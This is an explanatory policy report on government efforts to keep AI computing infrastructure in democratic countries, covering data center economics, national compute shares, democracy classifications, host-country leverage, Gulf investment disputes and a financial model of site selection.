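# Government policies that steer AI computing infrastructure toward democratic countries

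## What AI data centers are, where they are, and which countries count as democratic

Governments try to influence where companies build the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) through building permits, access to the electricity grid, tax breaks, public purchases, export licences for chips, and agreements with other governments. Some policy researchers want democratic governments to use these tools to keep most of the world's AI computing in democratic countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue for this in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They contend that the countries hosting the data centers will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Judging such policies requires knowing what these data centers are, how much computing each country hosts, who owns it, and which of the hosts are democracies.

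### What an AI data center consists of

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses specialized chips and the equipment that keeps them running. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, and high-speed network equipment connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single task. Transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid, cooling systems remove heat, and batteries or generators supply power during interruptions. People in the field call the chips' processing power "compute". The buildings have to be so large because training an AI model can take a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training xAI's model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years.

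*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a representative 200-megawatt (MW) training campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure. That is about $41 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW). Companies often cannot put the new equipment into their existing data centers, because AI chips draw far more power in the same floor space and many older buildings would need extensive refitting.

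The industry measures a data center's size in electricity, but published figures can measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility needs 20–50% more power than its chips do, and that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity. A site with 100 MW of chips would therefore need 120–150 MW in total and could draw 72–120 MW on average. A press release may give any of these numbers, or the much larger amount of power the developer hopes to have when the last phase of the campus is complete.

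### From announcement to operation

A project begins when the company, or a specialist developer working for it, looks for land near a strong transmission line. It often takes an option on the land before buying it. It applies for permits, which commonly cover land use, construction, water and generator emissions. It also requests a grid connection and joins the interconnection queue, the waiting list for these connections. Developers unwilling to wait can install behind-the-meter power, which is generation on the site, sometimes only until the grid connection is ready. Construction overlaps with these steps, since transformers and turbines can take so long to arrive that developers order them early.

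Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that suppliers typically deliver the chips at the end of construction, although long-term contracts with chip designers may fix delivery dates further ahead in future. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost shares, a finished shell without servers is only about a third of the eventual investment, and until the servers arrive, the owner may still be able to send them elsewhere. Data centers then start operating in stages. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them, or more than 200 MW, by December.

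Public discussion tends to conflate four stages of a data center project: announcement, approval, construction and operation. An announcement commits a company to very little, and the company may be talking to several regions about a single campus. Approval allows the company to build but doesn't require it to. Construction takes a lot of money, but the data center can't train AI models until it has power and chips. Only operating data centers count as capacity, because only they supply compute that someone can use and a government can regulate. The time from approval to the first running chips, known as time to power, varies considerably between countries.

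In the same month that Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a program to support large computing clusters in the European Union. A list of announced projects would have included both Abilene and the proposed gigafactories, but construction had not begun on any gigafactory a year later, when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their paper.

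Worldwide totals have the same problem. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency count of 93 large "AI factories" with around 50 GW of projected capacity. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites totaling 20.4 GW. The lists differ in other ways too, but much of the gap is probably because the agency's figure is for projected capacity. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, showed 76 large sites operating in November 2026, though a site listed as operating may still have most of its halls empty. The map also showed 20 sites under construction and another eight projects that local people or courts had contested, blocked or stopped.

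Records of smaller data centers are worse. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) tried to find out how many data centers were built in 2025 compared with earlier years, but could not.

### Where the compute is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that number includes data centers of every kind, so it is a poor measure of AI computing power. A better measure adds up the chips and converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing power. Most public estimates of this sort come from one research group, Epoch AI, so the limits of its data affect nearly everyone who writes on the subject.

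The most widely used figure comes from Epoch AI's database of large chip clusters. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the American figure and put the European Union below 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of global performance in March 2025, but considers the overall distribution broadly representative.

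In October 2026 the group published shares based on customs records instead. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese press article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, this method works because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged (joined with memory into finished units) in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China's share rises to 18% when measured by number of chips rather than computing power.

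Two methods that miss different things agree on the United States' share to within a few points, so that figure is fairly solid. China's share is much less certain. Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, news reports and social media before turning to satellite images and permits, so it is likely to miss projects that nobody publicizes. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites in one version of Epoch AI's data were Chinese. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned capacity.

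Customs records miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total near 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports for the world. Using the low or high smuggling estimate instead, with everything else held constant, puts China's share at about 9% or 17%. Smuggled chips also inflate the apparent total of the country they pass through, so Malaysia's real capacity is uncertain too.

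All these shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, chips sold in the past year account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Shares based on shipments also count some chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that delivered chips may need more time before a data center brings them online.

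Ownership is more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter. All five are American hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that have so far built mainly from their own cash flow. Their combined share is close to the 72% for American territory, but it includes compute they own abroad, such as at a Microsoft campus in the Netherlands. Other American firms also own chips, so total American ownership must exceed 71%.

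The companies that use AI data centers often don't own them. Epoch AI notes that most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they train on, and that much of the world's compute serves customers other than the top laboratories. The separation between owners and users is growing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the same five companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and says they are turning to leases and joint ventures in which outside investors own the buildings. One data center can therefore have a host country, a foreign owner and a user in a third country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar splits along the whole AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they track, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam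 hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor territory is enough to establish government control.

### Which hosts are democracies

Two published indices supply most of the classifications. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts, typically five or more for each indicator, to score political institutions. From those scores Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort 179 countries into four classes:

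- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of expression and association.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

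Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates the rights people have in practice. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives countries up to four points on each of 25 indicators and labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The classification of the United States matters most because the country hosts so much compute. Nord and colleagues moved it from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy. V-Dem's steering committee reports that the US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell in a single year from 0.75 to 0.57 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62). Freedom House recorded a smaller decline, of three points in the year and twelve since 2005, and still rates the country Free, at 81 out of 100.

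The share of AI compute in democracies depends heavily on how democracy is defined. At least 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 is in electoral democracies, but less than about 18% is in liberal democracies. The 18% is what remains after excluding the United States and China, and it still includes Britain, India and the Gulf states, which don't count as liberal democracies either. Many liberal democracies host very little compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to contain less computing power than one campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no public record of a major operating cluster in Italy, South Korea or Australia.

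Other countries are hard to classify because they sit near the line between democracy and autocracy. Nord and colleagues identify 21 that could belong on either side, including Malaysia (just inside democracy) and Indonesia (just outside). They class India as an electoral autocracy and don't consider it borderline. Freedom House rates all three Partly Free, which doesn't settle whether they are democracies. V-Dem's own steering committee endorses only the underlying indices, not the four-way typology.

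### Allies and trusted partners

American officials seldom use either index when they decide who may buy chips. They think in terms of allies and trusted partners, and neither group matches the list of democracies. Allies have a military relationship with the United States. They include Türkiye and Hungary, NATO members that were electoral autocracies at the end of 2025 according to Nord and colleagues, but exclude the democracies Ireland and Switzerland. "Major non-NATO ally" is a looser American legal status that gives a country access to defense equipment without a promise of defense.

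"Trusted partner" has no fixed meaning. The nearest thing to a standing list is Country Group A:5, the most favored group in US export rules. In 2025 it included India, Hungary and Türkiye but not Taiwan, a liberal democracy that makes most of the world's AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to chips. Its top tier of 18 partners included Taiwan but not India or Poland, which is a democracy and a NATO member. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

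| Host country | Class in Nord and colleagues, end of 2025 | Freedom House status | US military ally | Group A:5 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Finland, Norway | Liberal democracy | Free | NATO | Yes |
| Ireland | Liberal democracy | Free | No | Yes |
| France | Liberal democracy, possibly electoral | Free | NATO | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free | NATO | Yes |
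| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free (81) | n/a | n/a |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free (73) | Major non-NATO ally | No |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy, possibly autocracy | Partly Free | No | No |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, possibly democracy | Partly Free | No | No |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free (62) | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | No | No |
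| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Not Free | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Not Free | Major non-NATO ally (announced November 2025) | No |

Officials can still approve individual buyers in countries that are not on a favored list. In November 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department authorized sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

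### How to tell whether a policy changed anything

A campus built after a government offers a tax exemption might have been built anyway, so the exemption should be judged by its additionality, the part of the investment that would not have happened in that place without the policy. If a company builds 500 MW and would have built 400 MW anyway, the additionality is 100 MW, but the state has given up tax on all 500 MW. A policy meant to steer compute toward democracies must also increase the total capacity in democracies. If a campus moves from Germany to Finland, all of it is additional for Finland, but that total stays the same.

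Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a policy, so estimates of the policy's effect rest on indirect evidence, such as financial models. These models calculate a data center's life cycle value, which is all the cash it is expected to earn minus all it costs, discounted to today's money. Researchers then change one assumption at a time, such as the tax rate or the opening date, and recalculate the value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built such a model for a hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries. They call its conclusions "necessarily tentative" because it needs many contestable assumptions and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Such models also calculate what would be profitable, which may differ from what companies choose to do.

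Studying how investment responds to a policy change comes closer to measuring additionality. Researchers can compare investment before and after a tax break, or between similar states with and without one. But large AI campuses are few and take years to build, and chip supply, interest rates and electricity demand all shift in the meantime. Governments may also adopt a policy because investment is already on its way, which makes the policy look more effective than it was. The poor counts that stopped Yglesias are a problem here too.

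Executives know why they chose a site, but companies also have reasons to slant their public explanations. A firm that wants a subsidy has an incentive to say it could not build without one, and after receiving it, the firm can thank the government for making the project possible without losing anything. Companies' statements to shareholders deserve somewhat more weight, since securities law penalizes misleading them, but companies may still not build what they say they plan to.

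## Why the location of compute might matter, and how far ownership changes that

Steering a data center from one country to another is worth a government's effort only if the location affects more than local jobs. The argument that it does is that a host country can tax, inspect, regulate, requisition or cut off a data center on its territory, that these powers give it influence over AI, and that democracies would use this influence better than autocracies would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues defend most of this argument. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) supports many of the same policies but puts more weight on who supplies the compute than on where it is located. Egan wants American companies to supply much of the world's compute, while the United States and its closest allies keep the largest clusters.

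### What a host government can do to a data center

Most of these powers are routine. Besides taxing and inspecting a site, a host government can require cloud companies to take local partners or to keep certain data in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a company to be easier to regulate and bargain with once it has sunk money into a site in the country than when it serves local customers from a site on another continent.

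It is debatable how much of the money is sunk. Most of it goes on computing equipment, which an owner could in principle ship elsewhere, but the building and the grid connection have to stay. The host country's bargaining position is therefore strongest while the site is full of working chips, and weaker when the owner is deciding where to install the next generation.

Requisition, in which a government takes over private property in an emergency, is harder to assess because it has so little precedent with AI data centers. The closest power Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss is in the US Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others for scarce parts. They warn that using it could go wrong. A government that seized a data center would hold valuable chips, but it would still need engineers to run them and the developer's cooperation to obtain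 and update a leading model.

Cutting off a site is simpler, and its operators would lose a lot of revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW facility with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so shutting down 1 GW of new chips would cost the operators almost $2 billion a month. They compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's compute to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that even a share below 10% would be enough to do real harm if the threat were credible.

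Comparing host countries to OPEC overstates their leverage. OPEC governments mostly own the oil they hold back, and they can sell it later. A government that shuts down a data center idles somebody else's machines and loses the tax on them, and nobody can sell the lost computing hours afterward. Some customers would move their work to other countries, and future investors would be warier of building there. Because a shutdown would hurt the host this much, the threat is believable mainly in a serious crisis.

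### Whether those powers give it a say over AI

The most direct reason to want compute at home is military and intelligence work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government keeps control of its defense models and the data they process if it trains and runs them on its own soil, whereas a foreign provider might throttle its access in a crisis. Even a friendly provider may have to ration capacity if several governments are responding to the same emergency. This argument supports building a secure facility under the government's own control, but it doesn't obviously extend to a commercial campus that serves foreign customers. Such a campus could even make the host country a target. Iran's state news agency, for example, claimed that Iran's military had aimed at an Amazon site in Bahrain because it supported US forces.

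For most civilian purposes, a country can rent compute from abroad. Some privacy laws already require companies to process data locally, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the delay in reaching a distant data center matters little for most AI use today, though they expect it to matter more for self-driving cars and industrial robots. Their main argument against relying on foreign compute is that AI services can't be stockpiled, and in a crisis a remote supplier may raise prices, give scarce capacity to someone else or have to comply with sanctions. A local data center only partly solves this problem. It protects the country against a severed cable or a shortage elsewhere, but it may be no safer than a remote one if the foreign company running it changes its policy or that company's government imposes export controls.

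A Chinese company can also rent chips in a democratic country, so hosting data centers there does not by itself keep compute out of an autocracy's reach. Egan notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required cloud companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models (the most capable ones) on their chips. Preventing such access requires a rule like this and someone to check who the customers are.

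The tax argument depends on a forecast that AI will shift income from wages to corporate profits. If it does, countries that host none of the corporate activity could lose revenue without gaining a new source. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that data centers, local subsidiaries or revenue-sharing agreements would recover some of it. But a data center gives its host only a weak claim to tax those profits. The local subsidiary may only operate the building for its parent and report a modest fee as income, and governments competing for the investment often waive part of the tax, as India has with a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators. American companies that qualify for India's holiday would still owe US tax on their global profits, so some of the revenue would go to the United States instead of India.

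The argument depends most on the claim that hosting compute gives a government a say over the rules for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the countries where the leading developers are based "the first claim" on setting those rules, but expect hosts to have a substantial say over which safety tests developers must run and which uses are allowed. Examples of a host changing a foreign developer's model in this way are hard to find, but governments have gained influence by other means, such as a large market or a skilled testing agency. The European Union hosts little compute, yet its AI law applies to models sold in its market wherever they were trained, and Egan worries that European regulation could burden American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models because of its expertise. Hosting may still strengthen a government's position in such dealings.

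### What foreign owners keep

Phillips-Robins and colleagues raise the ownership objection themselves. A data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated. The host country does not automatically control the models trained there, and it depends on foreign suppliers for chips and networking equipment. Even a model that already runs on local servers will fall behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

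Hosts depend especially heavily on new chips because the world's stock is growing so fast. A government can seize the chips on its territory, but it cannot force suppliers to deliver more. At the recent pace of sales, if a host stopped receiving new chips, its share of the world total would fall by about 60% within a year, even if all its existing chips kept running.

Egan believes the supplier's hold also lasts. Customers can change AI models fairly easily, but replacing entire data centers costs so much that today's choices will shape the market for decades. Egan cites the precedent of 5G, the mobile network technology in which China's Huawei took an early lead. Operators had already installed Huawei's equipment widely by the time technical analysts concluded that nobody could isolate a network from the vendor that supplied it. The British operator BT estimated that removing the equipment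 would cost about $646 million over five years. "Decades" is probably too long for the chips, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume owners will replace every four years, but it's reasonable for the sites and their power supply.

Egan uses this history to warn countries that Beijing could use Chinese infrastructure to spy on them, censor what AI systems tell their citizens, or coerce their governments. The evidence of coercion is indirect, because it comes from trade disputes in which China was the buyer. China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon after a Chinese dissident won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, and it banned Australian rock lobster in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. These disputes are good evidence that China is willing to use economic pressure, but much weaker evidence of what it could do as a supplier of data centers.

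The warning about vendors also applies to American ones, and European governments have noticed. In April 2025 the European Commission called "excessive dependence" on infrastructure from outside the EU an economic security concern. The Dutch parliament approved motions for a national cloud platform under Dutch control. These governments want data centers to be domestically owned as well as domestically located, and a few companies can offer both. The French AI developer Mistral, for example, has invested billions in data centers in France and Sweden. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that domestic compute does not guarantee sovereignty over AI, but make the more modest and defensible claim that it makes influence far more likely.

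### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

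The government's reasons are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after a review.

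The order depended on the user's nationality and Anthropic's duties under US law, not on where the servers were. A German bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access whether the model ran in Frankfurt or in Virginia, and Germany's powers over a data center in Frankfurt could not have restored it. Anthropic mentions no exception for allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release.

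The lesson is limited because the suspension lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the government could not easily sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That offers foreign users some reassurance, but many of the alternatives are American too. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it shared the list of participants with officials. Officials approved the broader launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

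The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could matter more than the terms of the lease to an ally deciding whether to host American data centers.

Domestic compute would still have been useful in June, but only to a country that controlled the chips itself. Such a country could have kept running a domestic model or an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, though either would probably have been less capable than Fable 5.

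### Whether democracies would use the influence better

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give two reasons to prefer democratic hosts. The first is that AI could make repression easier. Autocrats have had to rely on skilled workers, who may demand rights, and on armies that can turn against them. AI could make them less dependent on both, and make surveillance cheaper. The second reason is the risk of accidents. The researchers blame the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea on secrecy, suppressed dissent and officials' reluctance to report bad news, and expect the same habits to make powerful AI more dangerous. They acknowledge that democracies fail too, but think democracies are better on average at airing dissent and correcting mistakes.

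The mechanism is plausible, but two Soviet disasters are not a systematic comparison. It also depends on open information and on institutions that can overrule the executive, which a country may lose while still holding elections. Nord and colleagues no longer class even the United States as a liberal democracy. The framework for AI releases is unpublished, which is the sort of secrecy that Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear in autocracies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to preserve a power to restrict dangerous models but make its use subject to disclosure and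 judicial review.

The argument for democratic hosts is therefore strongest where courts, legislatures and the press can check how the government uses its powers, and it is a weak reason to choose a host that is merely an ally.

### The dispute over the Gulf states

These disagreements all apply to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, where American companies plan to build a great deal of computing infrastructure although neither country is a democracy. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the UAE would reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies' data centers in the country. The plans include a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

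Egan argues for including them. Both countries have energy and money, and their rulers can clear regulatory obstacles quickly. The UAE has also agreed to match each facility it builds at home with an equivalent one in the United States, and it could help pay for data centers in poorer countries that American companies consider too risky to enter alone. If the United States refused to supply the Gulf, China might eventually do so, but for now it would struggle because it makes too few AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its 2025 output at 1–4% of American production. That shortage gives Washington leverage to demand security conditions, and Egan wants these to include checks of cloud customers and measures to stop chips from reaching China.

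Even Egan describes serious risks. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments, but they reportedly moved to another fund controlled by the same chairman. Saudi Arabia uses Huawei as its main 5G supplier, and its trade with China grew from $67 billion in 2020 to $107 billion in 2023. Egan also asks what would happen if the UAE built enough compute to overtake the United States and no longer needed it as a partner.

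Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states but not depend on them. They cite the governments' ties to Beijing, their interest in AI for surveillance and social control, and the danger of war. They describe the Gulf's ambition as becoming "the new AI oil states". They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. The Abu Dhabi campus, running constantly at 5 GW, would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 5% of that total, which is manageable. But AI data centers worldwide will probably draw more than 100 GW by 2030, and a constant 100 GW would take more electricity than the whole Gulf generated in 2023.

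Both sides would let American companies build in the Gulf, so they differ mainly over how much and on what conditions. That disagreement rests on whether power over compute lies with its owners and chip suppliers or with the host country. If it lies with owners and suppliers, American companies can use Emirati land and energy with little strategic downside, provided that the security conditions hold. If it lies with hosts, every additional gigawatt gives an autocracy more leverage. If hosting would give Germany real influence over AI, it would give the UAE some as well. Ownership can reduce a host's influence, but that argument applies to both countries.

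### Digital embassies

Some governments hope to let a data center operate under the law of a country other than the one it is in. In a digital embassy, or data embassy, a state keeps data on servers abroad under its own law, much as a host country respects the immunity of a diplomatic mission. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known agreement in 2017. Estonia stores backup copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected space without Estonia's permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would also let foreign customers of commercial data centers keep their data under a foreign state's law.

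Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that building data centers in the Gulf does nothing for countries whose laws require companies to process data at home. A digital embassy might satisfy such laws if the guest country agreed to treat the foreign site as its own territory for that purpose. It would also limit the host's right to search the servers or demand the data.

A digital embassy protects the guest only if the host keeps its promise. The host still controls the roads and power lines, and if it seized the servers, the guest would have little recourse beyond diplomacy. Estonia's arrangement is between two EU and NATO members and covers backups of public records, so it is weak evidence of how an autocracy would treat a data center campus worth billions of dollars during a crisis. A digital embassy also would not exempt the guest from US export controls on the chips or models.

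A treaty can also divide control without handing over jurisdiction. Egan suggests that Australia host frontier AI compute on the model of Pine Gap, a secret defense facility in Australia that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 and staff together. Australia would keep a presence inside the site. A host that grants a digital embassy, by contrast, gives up some of the powers that were supposed to make hosting valuable.

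### Whether a race between blocs weakens safety

Even if location matters, competing over it could be dangerous. Governments that fear falling behind have a reason to build quickly and to excuse developers from time-consuming safety tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a tight race pressures democracies to cut corners, but they argue that a clear democratic lead would relieve that pressure. They say they want "a shift in relative progress" rather than a faster buildout overall.

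Whether their policies would have that effect depends on what limits the buildout. If chips are scarce, faster permits in Germany mostly draw chips away from other countries and barely change the world total. If power is scarce, faster grid connections raise the total by putting chips to work that would otherwise have waited. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that power is the company's biggest problem. Most of their domestic proposals aim to shorten waits for power and permits, so these would probably speed up the whole buildout as well as shift it. Export controls come closer to a purely relative shift because they slow a rival without adding capacity at home, but they also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

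A lead in compute also may not produce a comfortable lead in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well, although the United States had several times as much compute as China at the time. Egan's explanation is that catching up is easier than going first, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Egan still expects the gap to widen as export controls take effect.

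American developers would still have commercial reasons to race one another even if the gap with China widened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies agree on common rules for safety testing and incident reporting, which could also restrain those companies. Egan adds that effective standards should eventually include China, because an accident there could harm people everywhere. A coalition formed to stay ahead of China may find it harder to negotiate such standards with China.

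## How companies decide where to build

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government that wants to move compute has to change what their boards consider worth building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built their financial model to find out which policies would do that. They conclude that getting a data center running sooner matters more to its owner than cheap power or tax breaks. Simple arithmetic explains most of this result, but the result holds only while data centers are very profitable. Studies of where companies have built only partly support it.

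### How the Carnegie model works

The model covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, a hyperscaler builds a 100 MW data center on an empty site, pays for it out of cash flow and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. A site of this size is now too small to train the most advanced models. But most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar results for a 1 GW campus.

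Revenue comes from renting out the chips. If each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, it brings in about $5,100 a month. At that rate, the estimate of nearly $200 million a month for a full site implies about 39,000 chips. The rental price falls every year as better chips appear, and after four years the owner replaces the chips and the cycle starts again. The estimate of profit is this revenue minus the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes.

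They count twelve years of cash flow this way, then add a terminal value, an estimate of what the site would be worth after that. They set it at eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). That may be generous, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of replacing chips, which a buyer would have to keep paying.

Finally, they discount all the cash flows at 6% a year after inflation, their estimate of what big technology companies pay for capital. A dollar received in one year is then worth about 94 cents today, and a dollar received in twelve years about 50 cents. They average the results for two cases, a site that generates its own power until the grid connection is ready and a site that waits for the grid. For the United States, the life cycle value is roughly $10 billion.

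### Why cheap land and labor matter so little

Nvidia's chips cost about the same everywhere, and they make up most of a project's cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that computing equipment accounts for around 70% (Epoch AI) or 80% (Bank of America) of capital spending. If everything else were 25% cheaper in one country than in another, the project would be only 5–7.5% cheaper there. Land is about 1% of the cost, and permit fees are less. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States but still ranks behind it because projects there take longer.

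Electricity is also a small expense compared with revenue. At an assumed U.S. price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 MW constantly costs about $66 million a year. A site that earns nearly $200 million a month can pay that bill with less than two weeks' revenue.

The table gives their estimates of how much value an American data center would lose from various changes.

| Change | Loss of life cycle value | Share of $10 billion |
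|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | 8.8% |
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4% |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | 3.5% |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million | 2.2% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.8% |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million | 1.7% |
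| Immediate federal tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million | 0.6% |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million | 0.6% |

### Where the cost of delay comes from

The delay result is easy to reproduce. Suppose a project is worth V today, and everything about it, costs included, happens one year later. At a discount rate r, it is now worth V/(1 + r), so the loss is:

V − V/(1 + r) = V × r/(1 + r)

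For a $10 billion project with a 6% discount rate, a year's delay loses $566 million, within 5% of the model's $543 million. The cost of a year's delay therefore depends almost entirely on the project's value and its owner's discount rate. Grid and permit details determine how long a delay lasts but barely affect the cost per year.

The formula assumes that the company can postpone its spending too, which is realistic if it knows about the delay early, because the chips usually arrive last. If the company has already spent an amount K, only the rest of the project moves back a year, and the loss rises to (V + K) × r/(1 + r). A 100 MW site costs about $4.1 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, and about a third of that goes on the building and its power supply. A year's wait for power would then cost the owner about $640 million if the building were empty and about $800 million if the chips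 were already inside. The second figure would be higher if it included the rental value the chips lose as newer ones come out. A delay that a company learns about late in construction therefore costs it more than an equally long delay it knew about from the start. Governments that can't connect sites quickly could still help by giving reliable dates.

An AI developer may also lose more than rent from a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with earlier access to compute can train better models, win customers with them and use them to build the next generation. This advantage, which they don't quantify, would make time even more important for companies such as Google that both own chips and develop models.

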